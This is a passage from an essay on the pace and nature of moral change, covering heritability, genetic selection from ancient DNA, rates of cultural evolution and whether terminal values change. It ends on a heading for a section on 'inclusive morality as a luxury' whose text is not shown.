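where m is the population's average and g and e are that person's deviations from it due to genes and environment. If g and e are independent, heritability is the variance of g divided by the sum of the two variances, and m does not appear. If a new law or a new argument raises everyone's score by 20 points, every twin correlation stays the same, and so does the heritability.

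Height shows that this can happen to a real trait. In rich countries it is about 80% heritable, yet the average height of Japanese people rose by three to four inches in about thirty years, according to a 2021 post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog, Why Evolution Is True. Genes change far too slowly to explain that. The example is imperfect, because some people in Japan ate much better than others just after the Second World War, so the heritability of height there was probably well below 70%. But even if heritability had been 100%, better food for everyone could have made the whole population taller.

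Likewise, twin studies before and after the long rise in American support for same-sex marriage might have found attitudes towards it equally heritable. Genes may help explain why some Americans accepted it early and others resisted. A woman with an inherited respect for authority might have opposed it in 1996, when the law did not recognise it, and a granddaughter with the same temperament might defend it today because it is legal.

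## How much slower is genetic change than cultural change?

Gene variants that affect how people think and feel become more or less common over time, and over thousands of years this could alter the motivations that cultures build on. Geneticists can now use ancient DNA to measure how fast variants have spread, but nobody has yet traced a moral value this way.

### One generation of selection

Breeders of animals and plants use a short formula, the breeder's equation, to predict how far a trait's average will move from one generation to the next:

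R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the difference between the trait's average in the whole population and its average among those who become parents, counting each parent once per child. h² is the trait's heritability, and R is the resulting change in the population's average.

Suppose that readiness to obey authority has a heritability of 0.3, and that obedient people have slightly more children, so that the selection differential S is 0.05 standard deviations. The next generation would be 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 standard deviations more obedient on average. At that pace, the average would rise by one standard deviation in about 67 generations, or roughly 1,900 years if a generation lasts 29 years. The average person would then be more obedient than 84% of the people alive at the start.

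Biologists apply the same formula to wild animals. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* describes red deer in which females that gave birth earlier in the year left more offspring, with a selection differential of 1.37 days. With a heritability of 0.17, the formula predicts births about a quarter of a day earlier each generation, or 1.45 days earlier over the 45 years of the study.

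The formula can overstate the genetic change. For example, poor schooling might make people more obedient and also lead them to have children earlier and more often. Obedient people would then have larger families, but the genetic variants that dispose people to obedience would not necessarily spread. The estimate of 67 generations also assumes that obedience keeps the same advantage for 19 centuries.

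### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and neighbouring regions over the past 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. A genetic variant may become common in a region because it helped the people who carried it, or because people who already had it moved there. To tell these apart, the researchers used the genetic similarity between individuals to predict how common each variant should be, then tested whether knowing when people had lived improved the prediction. If it did, the variant's frequency had kept changing in one direction across populations, as directional selection would produce.

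They found 479 independent places in the genome where the probability of directional selection was above 99%. Earlier ancient-DNA studies had found at most about 21. Outside the HLA region, a cluster of immune genes, the median selection coefficient was 0.86% a generation. Even so, directional selection explained only about 2% of the changes in how common genetic variants were. Migration, chance and other kinds of selection caused the rest.

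Selection was easiest to find in genes that affect the blood and immune system. The researchers compared how much of a trait's heritability came from the strongly selected variants with how much came from an equal number of ordinary ones. A ratio of 1 means no enrichment. The ratio was 5.7 for blood, immune and inflammatory traits, 1.23 for behavioural traits (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.46) and 0.99 for mental and psychiatric traits (0.90 to 1.08). Both intervals include 1, so the researchers did not detect enrichment for behavioural or for mental and psychiatric traits.

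That test can miss selection on traits that depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects, as most psychological traits do. Akbari and colleagues therefore also used polygenic scores, which add up many variants and weight each by its link with a trait in people today. Over ten thousand years, the score for household income rose by 1.12 standard deviations, intelligence tests by 0.74 and years of schooling by 0.63. The score for schizophrenia fell by 0.74 and the score for smoking by 0.68.

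Migration probably doesn't fully explain these trends. The score for height also seemed to have changed enormously before the researchers corrected for migration and mixing, but the correction removed that trend and left the others. The schooling score also rose when the researchers used weights from studies of East Asians, whose population history is different. Weights from comparisons within families gave weaker support.

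It is much less clear what selection favoured. Household income did not exist in the Stone Age, and for most of the period nobody went to school. The variants that raise the schooling score overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of traits linked to diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* warns that the results do not mean Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier. A polygenic score also captures only part of a trait. If the correlation between score and trait is 0.3, a shift of one standard deviation in the score accounts for a shift of only 0.3 standard deviations in the trait.

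Akbari and colleagues show that inherited influences on behaviour can shift noticeably in ten thousand years. None of the traits they discuss is a moral value, so the study does not show that people's sympathy, sense of fairness or respect for authority shifted too.

We also can't multiply these shifts by ten to predict the next hundred thousand years. If selection this strong had acted steadily for tens of thousands of years, many variants would by now be universal in one population and absent from another, but geneticists know of only a handful. The researchers conclude that selection on particular variants must have changed over time. For example, one variant that makes people highly susceptible to tuberculosis rose from almost nothing to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%. They also conclude that selection may have intensified in the past ten thousand years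 as people's ways of living changed.

### Genes and opinions on one scale

To compare the spread of a variant with the spread of an opinion, we need a common unit. Log-odds are a convenient one. If a share p of a population has a variant or holds an opinion, its log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p)).

A steady reproductive advantage adds the same amount to a variant's log-odds each generation, however rare or common the variant is. When an opinion spreads along the S-shaped curve described in earlier sections, its log-odds also rise at a constant rate.

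Support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% to 71% in 26 years, an increase of 1.89 in log-odds (from −0.99 to 0.90). In Akbari and colleagues' model, people with two copies of a variant get the full advantage s and people with one copy get half, so the variant's log-odds change by s/2 per generation. With s at 0.0086, an increase of 1.89 takes about 440 generations, or 12,700 years, so opinion moved about 490 times as fast. If a single copy gave the full advantage, the variant would need half as long, still more than 6,000 years.

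Both examples are unusually fast for their kind of change. Opinion on few other subjects has moved as far as opinion on same-sex marriage, and the 479 places in the genome stood out from millions of variants. The table therefore adds some other cases.

| What changes | Time to move as far as from 27% to 71% |
| --- | --- |
| American support for same-sex marriage | 26 years |
| The median American attitude in Davis's study | about 160 to 315 years |
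| A variant with s = 11.1% | about 1,000 years |
| A trait with h² = 0.3 and S = 0.05 | about 2,300 years |
| A variant with s = 0.86% | about 12,700 years |

The second row uses the pace of the median attitude in Davis's data, 0.15 to 0.3 percentage points a year. It converts that pace to log-odds as if support were near 50% and holds the log-odds rate constant. The third uses the strongest selection that Akbari and colleagues mention, which acted on a variant that raises the risk of multiple sclerosis and spread in northern Europe thousands of years ago. The fourth assumes that people's underlying degrees of approval follow a bell curve and that those above a certain threshold say yes. Raising the share who say yes from 27% to 71% then takes a shift of about 1.17 standard deviations, or 78 generations at 0.015 standard deviations each.

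The comparison is only an illustration, because no single genetic variant makes people approve of same-sex marriage. The fourth row is the most relevant to values. A trait that depends on thousands of variants can change a lot while each variant becomes only slightly more common, so the inherited part of a disposition could change several times faster than the typical selected variant. It would still change far more slowly than the median attitude.

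### Why short intervals look fast

Another weakness of the table is that it compares changes in opinion over 26 years with genetic changes over thousands of years. Almost any kind of change looks faster over short intervals, as it did in Gallup's marriage polls.

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, measured this effect. He collected 573 rates of change in human technologies from archaeological studies, covering such things as the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the width of clay pipe stems, and compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of animals. He expressed both in darwins, a unit of proportional change:

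rate = ln(x₂ / x₁) / Δt,

where x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes at the start and the end and Δt is the time between them in millions of years.

Both kinds of rate fell steeply as the interval grew. Perreault attributes this to increases and decreases partly cancelling out over a long period, and to many traits no longer changing once they work well enough, so that the same total change is divided by a longer time. The table shows the typical rates he estimated.

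| Interval | Animal bodies | Human technologies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 14,707 darwins (a change of 1.4%) | 21,989 darwins (2.2%) |
| 1,000 years | 61 darwins (6%) | 349 darwins (42%) |

After the correction, culture still changed faster, by a factor of 1.5 over one year and almost 6 over a thousand years, but there was no difference over about a month. Many of the animals that changed rapidly breed within months, so Perreault repeated the comparison per generation, counting a human generation as 20 years and leaving out fossils. Measured this way, culture changed faster over every interval.

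These results suggest that the 490-fold gap is partly an effect of the different intervals over which the rates were measured. In Perreault's data, the rate of change in technologies falls roughly with the 0.6th power of the interval. If opinions behaved the same way, a rate measured over ten thousand years would be about one thirty-sixth of a rate measured over 26 years, and the gap would shrink to about 14-fold. This is speculative, because the data cover technologies rather than opinions and no polls span ten thousand years. But moral attitudes can change back and forth quickly for centuries without ending up far from where they began.

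Perreault says it is unclear whether his findings extend to social norms. Currie and Mace (2014), in *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates in different world regions*, offer some evidence that norms change faster than practical customs. They studied 28 customs and institutions in 100 Austronesian-speaking societies in Southeast Asia and the Pacific and 112 Bantu-speaking societies in Africa. They used family trees of the languages to estimate how often each custom had changed as the societies split and spread. In both regions, social arrangements such as class divisions and inheritance rules had changed more often than farming methods and building styles.

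Currie and Mace suggest that a bad way of getting food hurts people quickly and obviously, which discourages experiments, while the effects of an inheritance rule are harder to judge. If so, Perreault's data on technologies may understate how fast norms change. But Currie and Mace estimated only which traits changed more often than others, not how many years a change took, and their data describe institutions rather than moral judgements.

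In a later study that seems to contradict Perreault, Armand Leroi of Imperial College London and his colleagues measured changes in songs, novels, scientific articles and cars. According to Scientific American, these changed about as fast as many animal populations, though biologists had chosen those animals in the hope of seeing rapid evolution. Inside Science adds that the cultural trends tended to reverse over longer periods. But an animal that breeds every year goes through 60 generations in the time humans take for two, so culture could change no faster than moths or finches and still change much faster than human genes.

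### Culture changes which genes spread

Cultural and genetic change also affect each other, and the classic example is milk. Most people gradually stop making lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, after early childhood. Some have a genetic variant that keeps them making it, a trait called lactase persistence. Evershed and colleagues (2022), in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, describe it as the most strongly selected single-gene trait of the past 10,000 years. The variant is little use to adults who never drink milk, so it could spread only after people began keeping animals for milk.

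Evershed and colleagues examined around 7,000 fat residues in pottery from more than 550 archaeological sites and found that Europeans had used milk widely since the first farmers. Signs of unstable populations and crowded settlements explained the spread of the gene variant for lactose tolerance better than the amount of milk people used. They propose that milk seldom seriously harmed healthy adults without the variant, but could help to kill those already weakened by hunger and disease, as described in the University of Bristol's *Famine and disease drove the evolution of lactose tolerance in Europe*. On this account, the cultural practice of using milk made the variant advantageous, and famine and infection determined how strong the advantage was.

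Akbari and colleagues found that selection on immune, heart and metabolic traits was stronger in the Bronze Age than before, perhaps because farming had led people to eat new diets, live in larger groups and keep animals close by. Rapid cultural change can therefore speed up genetic change.

Moral rules could do the same. Suppose a society executes the most violent 1% of each generation before they have children. If the tendency to violence follows a bell curve, this lowers the parents' average by 0.027 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.3, the next generation is about 0.008 standard deviations less violent. After 500 years the total drop would be about 0.14 standard deviations, if the rule and the kind of person it caught stayed the same. Few laws have lasted that long, and a society that dropped the rule after a century would have shifted the average by less than 0.03.

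### Are people's values under selection today?

Values can also affect which genes spread by influencing how many children people have. In *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism*, Akaliyski, Bowen and colleagues (2026) scored people's views from 0 to 100 using survey questions about women's right to work, their suitability as political leaders and the importance of university for girls. Among women aged 40 to 49 in the same country, those whose views were one standard deviation (about 28 points) more egalitarian had 0.10 fewer children, compared with an average of about 2.2.

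These figures can be put into the breeder's equation. Dividing 0.10 by 2.2 gives a selection differential of about 0.046 standard deviations against egalitarian views, assuming that men show the same pattern. If the heritability of these views is 0.3, which is only a guess for so many countries, each generation would be genetically disposed to be 0.014 standard deviations less egalitarian than the last. The average country's score rose from 52.1 to 62.5 between 1995 and 2022, or 0.37 standard deviations in about one generation. Cultural change therefore moved the average roughly 27 times as far, and in the opposite direction.

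Even the small genetic effect is probably an overestimate. When the researchers controlled for education, income, age and town size, the link between views and number of children shrank by about half. More schooling may lead women both to have fewer children and to hold more egalitarian views. If so, much of the selection differential is not due to selection on the views.

Parents also teach their children, so differences in family size affect culture more than they affect genes. Vogl and Freese (2020), in *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values*, estimate that opposition to same-sex marriage in the United States from 2004 to 2018 was 3 to 4 points higher than it would have been if conservatives had not come from larger families. That estimate includes what children learned at home, so the genetic part must be smaller.

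DNA provides more direct evidence. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, compared 33 polygenic scores with how many children several hundred thousand British people had. Scores that predict more education, higher earnings and better health were associated with having fewer children. The averages of several scores changed by about 5% of a standard deviation across 30 years of births, though emigration and differences in who volunteered for the study may have contributed.

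The closest thing to a value in their study was attitude to risk, which the survey measured with one yes-or-no question. It predicted how many children people had, but controlling for it left the links between polygenic scores and family size at 98% of their previous strength. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui conclude that risk-taking is not an important route for selection, and that it is too early to say whether selection today matters much for the average of any trait.

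A decline of 5% of a standard deviation in 30 years would add up to almost 17 standard deviations if it continued for ten thousand years. But the scores for intelligence and schooling in Akbari and colleagues' ancient samples rose over that time, by less than one standard deviation. Selection has also lowered the schooling score in Iceland over the past century. Genetic change, like cultural change, looks fast over short intervals because it does not keep going in the same direction.

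The reason may be partly economic. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui argue that people who can earn more can afford more children, but also lose more income when they take time off to raise them. The lost income seems to matter more among poorer people and single parents, while the two effects roughly balance among richer people. Among women who had their first child at 22 or later, many of the links between scores and family size were reversed. Cheaper childcare or later parenthood could therefore weaken or reverse selection within a few decades. Shifting an inherited disposition by one standard deviation would probably take dozens of generations of selection in the same direction, unless people deliberately edit their descendants' genes. The laws, jobs and customs that set that direction can change within a single generation.

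## When morality changes, do terminal values change too?

The gap between the speeds of cultural and genetic change suggests an argument that moral change never reaches what people ultimately want:

1. The genome sets people's terminal values.
2. The genome has hardly changed in recorded history.
3. So moral change is change in beliefs, circumstances and instrumental values.

Ancient DNA supports the claim that the genome has hardly changed, at least over the few centuries in which the best-known moral changes took place. The claim that the genome sets terminal values is more doubtful. If "terminal value" means a want that evolution built in, the claim is true by definition, but then the conclusion is only that built-in wants have stayed the same, which few people would dispute. If the term means anything a person wants for its own sake, the claim needs evidence.

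"Sets" is ambiguous too. The genome might give everyone the same ends, or the same way of picking up ends from the people around them. In the second case, an unchanged genome will produce different terminal values in different societies, just as a nearly unchanged genome produced taller people in Japan once diets improved. The conclusion follows only if the genome supplies the ends themselves.

### The same concerns, new verdicts

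The best case for a fixed core of values starts from examples in which people's moral judgments changed but what they cared about did not. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed that babies hardly felt pain. Practice changed when research showed that babies do feel pain. The doctors already cared about suffering, since they gave older patients anaesthetics, and they had now learned that newborns suffered too.

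Verdicts can also change without any new facts, if people hear arguments that appeal to concerns they already have. This happens in Strimling and colleagues' model, where liberals drift towards the side with better harm and fairness arguments and conservatives follow. For example, liberals might switch to that side 10% of the time when they hear an argument for it, but switch away only 6% of the time when they hear an argument for the other side. Conservatives would switch 10% of the time in either direction. The arguments and the proportion of liberals stay constant. A society's morality could therefore change completely while everyone's concerns remained the same.

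The team's first large test covered 74 issues and more than 40 years of American polls. According to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, opinions that people defend with arguments about harm and fairness gained support, and they gained it faster the more closely they were connected to those arguments. Opinions based on authority, purity or loyalty sometimes gained support for a while but lost it in the long run, among both liberals and conservatives.

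To measure the connection, the researchers asked people a moral question, such as whether they favoured the death penalty for murder. People ticked the general arguments that supported their own answer, for example that someone is denied their rights, and then those that opponents would use. If 60% tick an argument for an opinion and 20% tick it against, the difference is 0.4. An opinion's "argument advantage" is the average difference over all the arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty, and can range from −1 to 1. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) found largely similar scores among men and women, young and old, and liberals and conservatives.

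Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, then used the scores to make forecasts. They assumed that the log-odds of each opinion rise or fall at a steady rate,

rate = α + β × argument advantage,

and estimated α and β from past trends on many issues together. The table compares the typical error of these forecasts (the square root of the mean squared error) with that of two simpler methods.

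| Forecasting method | Error for 2018, forecasting from 2010 | Error for 2021, forecasting mostly from 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Argument advantage | 4.5 points | 5.4 points |
| Continue the past trend | 5.3 points | 5.4 points |
| Assume no change | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

The 2018 results probably make the theory look better than it is, because people seem to have rated the arguments after much of the change had happened. The 2021 forecast is a fairer test, since the researchers registered it before the data came out. It got the direction of change right for 68% of 60 opinions, against 50% expected from guessing, and explained 13% of the variation in how far opinions moved. Without 14 questions related to the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol, these figures rise to 76% and 39%, but the researchers decided to exclude those questions only after seeing the results.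 The survey had also moved online, and its response rate had fallen from 60% to 17%, so some of the apparent change may be due to differences in who answered.

The forecasts are a modest success. They show that opinion tends to move towards the side with better harm and fairness arguments, but not that the arguments cause the shift. People may settle on an opinion first and look for arguments afterwards. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* describes work by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues in which people often used harm arguments strategically when debating women's control over their bodies. Even then, someone who invents a harm to win a debate must expect the audience to care about harm. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people arguments on nine issues and found some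 direct evidence of persuasion. Harm and fairness arguments were generally more persuasive than the others, especially among liberals, though earlier experiments had mixed results.

### What else could have changed

A rival explanation fits the polls equally well. Suppose that people judge a practice by adding up its effects on everyone they care about:

score = Σ wₖ × cᵢ × eᵢₖ, summed over all people i and all concerns k.

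Here eᵢₖ is the practice's apparent effect on person i with respect to concern k, such as harm or authority. The weight wₖ is how much that concern matters, and cᵢ is how much person i counts, from 0 for an outsider to 1 for a close relative. People approve if the score is positive. The doctors revised a value of eᵢₖ when they learned that babies feel pain.

But a verdict can also flip because a weight changes. Suppose a practice affects a single person, who counts fully, and scores +2 on liberty and −3 on authority. With both weights at 1, the total is −1, and people disapprove. If the weight on authority falls to 0.5, the total becomes +0.5, and they approve. No factual belief has changed and no concern has disappeared. The weights and the scope (the set of values of c) are both part of the utility function, so a change in either is a change in terminal values.

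Opinion trends cannot show whether the weight people give each moral concern stayed constant. The fixed-concern model predicts that opinions with good harm and fairness arguments will gain popularity, but the same would happen if people everywhere had slowly come to care less about authority and purity. Opinions supported by authority, loyalty and purity arguments would then have lost popularity. This matches Strimling and colleagues' worldwide study, in which the correlation between support from these arguments and change in popularity was −0.65 across 33 issues.

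Comparisons between societies suggest that the genome, at least, does not fix the weight people give to each moral concern. The same researchers had questionnaire results on moral concerns from 48 of the societies. In every society, people relied more on average on harm and fairness than on authority, loyalty and purity, but the gap varied considerably. Cultures diverge quickly, so genetic differences probably explain little of this variation. Eriksson and colleagues expect everyday norms to change when people's priorities among these concerns shift.

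### When a means becomes an end

Another objection to the fixed core is that people can come to want something for its own sake after first wanting it as a means. A woman befriends a colleague because he can help her career. Twenty years later, both have retired and he can no longer help her, but she would still cross the country to see him. She now values his company for its own sake, an end her genes did not specify even if they gave her the capacity for friendship.

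Moral norms can take hold in a similar way. In *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of the podcast *Minds Almost Meeting*, the philosopher Agnes Callard describes valuing something as being disposed to believe it is valuable, to want to engage with it, and to feel loss or anger when it is threatened. A child who learns a rule from adults can acquire all of these dispositions without hearing what the rule is for. People may then keep following the rule after it has stopped serving its purpose. The economist Nunn (2022) argues that relying on tradition can be an effective way to make decisions, but that traditions change slowly and may stop being beneficial when the world changes.

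People may keep following an old rule because they value it for its own sake, or because they wrongly believe that it still works. Only someone who follows the rule despite knowing that it no longer works clearly values it as an end.

Phil Goetz instead took the speed of moral change as evidence that the values people would list as terminal are not terminal at all. He challenged a critic to list some, and predicted that they would contradict one another, change quickly within people and societies, and include things that most of us would rather be rid of. But rapid change rules them out only if terminal values have to be constant, which is the point in dispute. If people want these things for their own sake, the rapid change is evidence that terminal values can change rapidly. Terminal values can also conflict. A father may want both his daughter's safety and her independence for their own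 sake, and weigh one against the other whenever she asks to go out.

### Two tests

Two tests can help distinguish a change of ends from a change of means. The first is whether a disagreement would remain if both sides had the same factual beliefs. If it would, they probably differ in their ends or in how much weight they give them. The second is whether people would keep a value after learning that it was no longer useful. Neither test is conclusive, partly because a terminal value can also die out when adults stop teaching it.

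Defenders of American slavery claimed that enslaved people could not govern themselves and that abolition would ruin the economy. Correcting these beliefs might have changed some minds. But slaveholders could see the suffering, and they described scars from whipping in their newspaper advertisements for runaways. Thomas Jefferson wrote that slavery was unjust, yet he owned more than 600 people during his life and freed very few of them. He agreed with abolitionists on that judgment and on many of the facts, but he gave other people's freedom less weight relative to his own comfort.

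The abolitionists' best-known slogan, "Am I not a man and a brother?", could change e, c or both in the formula. The word "man" counters the belief that Africans are less than human, while "brother" is an appeal to count a stranger as family.

Most owners probably wanted slavery for the labour and wealth it brought. Aristotle wrote that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. But many white Southerners defended racial hierarchy for a century after abolition, which suggests that it had become an end in itself for some of them, although segregation also brought them cheap labour and political power. Slavery therefore only partly fits the argument that a core of values stays fixed. Beliefs and economic interests changed, but the range of people whose freedom was valued for its own sake very probably changed too.

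Australians and Pakistanis have moved in opposite directions on whether children should learn obedience, but survey respondents were not asked why they valued it. A farming family may need children who do as they are told, while parents who expect their children to need initiative at work may not. If each family is right about its own circumstances, they could disagree about obedience and still both want their children to do well.

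Two related questions in Strimling and colleagues' data come closer to testing terminal values, because they concern respect or obedience when the usual reason for it is missing. The table shows them beside three other opinions. A factor above 1 means the opinion became more common.

| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change in odds every ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | × 1.90 |
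| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | × 0.79 |
| One must always love and respect one's parents, whatever their faults | −0.15 | × 0.93 |
| One should follow a superior's instructions even when not fully agreeing | −0.32 | × 1.00 |
| It can be justified for parents to beat their children | −0.28 | × 1.15 |

Belief in unconditional respect for parents fell by less than two percentage points a decade, and belief in following instructions did not change. This is weak evidence that deference is a stable end and that the larger changes in how people raise children concern means. A worldwide average can hide opposite trends, and people may follow instructions they disagree with to keep their jobs. Acceptance of beating children rose slightly in the 35 countries with data, despite arguments that it harms them.

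**Honour.** In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought a duel with a peer who had insulted him. By the 1850s duelling had practically disappeared in Britain. Some duellists had never thought it right. Before the 1804 duel in which Aaron Burr killed him, Alexander Hamilton wrote that he opposed duelling on moral and religious grounds but could not refuse without losing his influence in public life. Critics of duelling agreed with him on both points. He duelled as a means of keeping that influence.

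The speed of the decline suggests that many others felt the same. Once a duel brought a gentleman ridicule or dismissal from the army instead of respect, few were willing to fight one. But some men thought disgrace was worse than death, even apart from its consequences, and their grandchildren saw no disgrace in leaving an insult unanswered. In those families a terminal value faded, although the wish for other people's respect, from which it had grown, remained.

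### Hanson's difficulty

These cases raise the question of why anyone would accept new values. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, Robin Hanson points out that people fear mind control more than lies, because they may still correct a false belief but would not want their old values back once their deep values had changed. Yet people freely adopt the changing values of their culture. During his life, Hanson has seen religion and patriotism decline and acceptance of gay and transgender people grow. Older people remember being taught the opposite, and they had often already heard and rejected the arguments that now support the new values.

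As Hanson understands standard decision theory, new information can change an agent's beliefs but never its preferences. He accepts the theory, so he reasons that if people choose to accept their culture's new values, those values must be subgoals that serve some deeper, constant value. He is unsure what that value could be.

The reasoning behind the difficulty is simple. Let a be the best action by a woman's present values, and a′ the action she would take after adopting new ones. Judged by her present values, switching costs her

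EU(a) − EU(a′),

which cannot be negative, since a is the best she can do. She should switch only if doing so brings some other benefit that is larger than the cost. If a is worth 10 to her and a′ is worth 8, and her friends' approval of the switch is worth 3, she gains by switching. She might gain even more by pretending to switch, if nobody found out.

Hanson proposes that the deeper value is the respect of one's associates. This fits the end of duelling well, but it does not explain where new values come from. If everyone copied whatever earned respect, nobody would have started campaigning against slavery while it was respectable. It also does not explain why opinion tends to move towards the side with better arguments about harm and fairness. One of Hanson's readers suggested that prominent people gain prestige by expressing values that already appeal to others. That would help to explain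 the direction of change, but only if people also care about things other than respect.

Another reply is that values can change without violating decision theory. A reader of Hanson's *Why Modernist Value Changes?* who had specialised in decision theory wrote that the theory requires one value function within each decision problem, but not the same one across problems. This seems right. The expected utility formula ranks choices given a person's values, but doesn't explain how the person came to have them. The calculation above gives the woman a reason to resist a change she can foresee and refuse, but most people absorb their culture's values without facing such a choice. Hanson says in the same essay that humans often change their basic values.

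Cohort replacement also explains part of the change, because a society's values can shift as younger generations replace older ones, even if no individual changes their mind. But many adults did change their minds about same-sex marriage, so cohort replacement can't explain all of it.

The most far-reaching reply is that people do not have the cleanly separate values and beliefs that the theory assumes. Conjecture's *Human decision processes are not well factored* argues that humans do not have separate values, models of the world and decision theories, and can at best make them consistent in one area at a time, with effort. On Callard's account, valuing something includes believing that it is valuable, so an argument that undermines the belief can weaken the value. A reader of *Old Folks See Culture Change* regards "beliefs" and "values" as idealisations that predict behaviour only within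 certain limits.

If this is right, some moral changes can't be definitely classified as changes of belief or of terminal value. The distinction would still be useful in other cases. The doctors who began to give newborns anaesthetics, for example, changed a belief on any reasonable account. But the fixed-core argument requires every moral change to be a change in beliefs or means, and many may have no definite classification.

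A constant core could still be defined as a single terminal value, to do whatever is best, but it would have no content. All other changes would then be changes of belief about what is best. A duellist and a pacifist would have the same terminal value, and knowing it would not help anyone predict what either would do.

Callard and Hanson also discuss how an adult's values might change. Callard says that people can check whether their values are compatible, such as wanting more dresses and wanting space in the bedroom, but that this doesn't change what matters most to them. She says deeper change comes from learning to appreciate something more fully, while other things become less important. Hanson thinks there are many other ways, such as spending time with people who have different values. As an example of a large change in himself, he says he came to care less about the usual markers of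 status and more about other kinds of success. He seems to have wanted both all along, but in different proportions.

### Weights, scope and the list of concerns

Good evidence shows that the weights people give their values, and the scope of those values, can change. Societies whose members are genetically similar weigh authority and purity very differently, and the end of legal slavery is hard to explain without a change in whose freedom counted. Scope can also narrow, as the falling support for immigrants' rights suggests. These are changes in terminal values in the ordinary sense. The fixed-core argument therefore does not explain moral change in general, although many changes began with new beliefs.

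There is much less evidence that the basic list of human concerns has changed. Harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and respect are recognisable in the oldest moral writings and in nearly every society anthropologists have described. Even the duellists' honour looks like an unfamiliar form of an old concern.

But the list may look constant partly because its headings are so broad. "Purity" can cover both a medieval rule about fasting and a modern dislike of processed food, and with headings this broad, almost any new value will fit under one of them. Researchers also decide in advance which concerns the questionnaires cover, so they can detect a concern gaining or losing weight but would miss one they didn't ask about.

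## Does cultural value change tend towards an equilibrium?

People's values may be moving towards a particular endpoint even as people change how much weight they give to authority or fairness, and whose interests they count. Some philosophers and social scientists think values are moving either towards the outlook of people who feel safe or towards the moral truth. Robin Hanson thinks modern cultures have lost whatever used to keep their values on course. A simple model makes these views easier to compare, since each is a claim about what pulls on values and how strongly.

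### Pull, target and noise

Let v be a society's average position on some value, in standard deviations of individual opinion, and let t count decades. Then

v(t+1) = v(t) + k(θ(t) − v(t)) + noise.

Here θ is the position towards which present conditions pull the society, and k is the share of the remaining gap that closes each decade. The noise covers scandals, gifted campaigners and other chance events. The toy model of approval in the first section has the same form, with k equal to a + b and θ equal to a/(a + b), though its rates are per year rather than per decade.

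If θ stays fixed and k is between 0 and 1, values settle around θ. With k at 0.2, 0.8ⁿ of the gap between a society's values and θ remains after n decades, so the gap halves in ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1 decades. Noise keeps them fluctuating. If it typically moves values by 0.1 standard deviations a decade, their typical distance from θ levels off at about 0.17 standard deviations.

If k is 0, values drift freely, because nothing corrects the random changes and they accumulate. The typical distance from the starting point grows without limit, in proportion to the square root of time, reaching 0.32 standard deviations after a century and 1 after a thousand years.

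The target can also move. Suppose θ shifts by c each decade. The gap then grows by c and shrinks by k times its size each decade, so it stops changing when it reaches c/k. With c at 0.1 and k at 0.2, the society eventually trails θ by 0.5 standard deviations, so its values suit the conditions of 50 years earlier. If conditions then stopped changing, half of the gap would close in 31 years.

A society may also have several possible equilibria, because people often copy the majority. Suppose θ is 10% approval when fewer than half of people approve of something, and 90% when more than half do. With k still at 0.2, a society at 49% falls to about 41% in ten years and continues towards 10%, while a society at 51% rises to about 59% and continues towards 90%. A single event that raised approval in the first society from 49% to 51% would therefore permanently change where it ends up, which social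 scientists call path dependence.

The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that Chinese foot-binding was a trap of this kind. No family could easily stop alone, because its daughters would struggle to marry. Reformers therefore asked families to pledge together not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. This would help explain how a nearly universal custom could vanish within a generation.

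### Does security make liberal values stable?

Inglehart and Norris, in *Trump and the Populist Authoritarian Parties* (2017), add tolerance of outsiders to the effects Inglehart ascribes to security, and attribute broad cultural changes in rich democracies to 35 exceptionally secure years after the Second World War. In the model, security sets θ, so a country that became safe and prosperous and stayed so would settle at a liberal level. This would take decades, because people's outlook depends heavily on the conditions of their youth, and much of the change has to wait for younger cohorts to replace older ones.

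The same theory predicts that values move in the other direction when security falls. Insecure people unite behind strong leaders, reject outsiders and insist on conformity. Inglehart and Norris attribute the growth of xenophobic parties partly to three decades in which many people lost real income and job security while large numbers of immigrants and refugees arrived. If so, a liberal equilibrium lasts only as long as people feel secure.

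Wealth and health also predict value change less well than the theory implies. In the worldwide surveys, rising incomes did not make most non-Western countries more liberal. Akaliyski and colleagues grouped countries by the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Between 1995 and 2022, support for women's equality in work, education and politics kept rising in the most developed group. It almost stopped rising in the next group after the late 2000s, and by 2022 it had fallen in the two least developed groups. Yet life expectancy had risen in every region of the world. A defender of the theory could answer that people can live longer and still feel insecure, but researchers would then need to measure insecurity separately from the values it is supposed to explain.

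### Inclusive morality as a luxury

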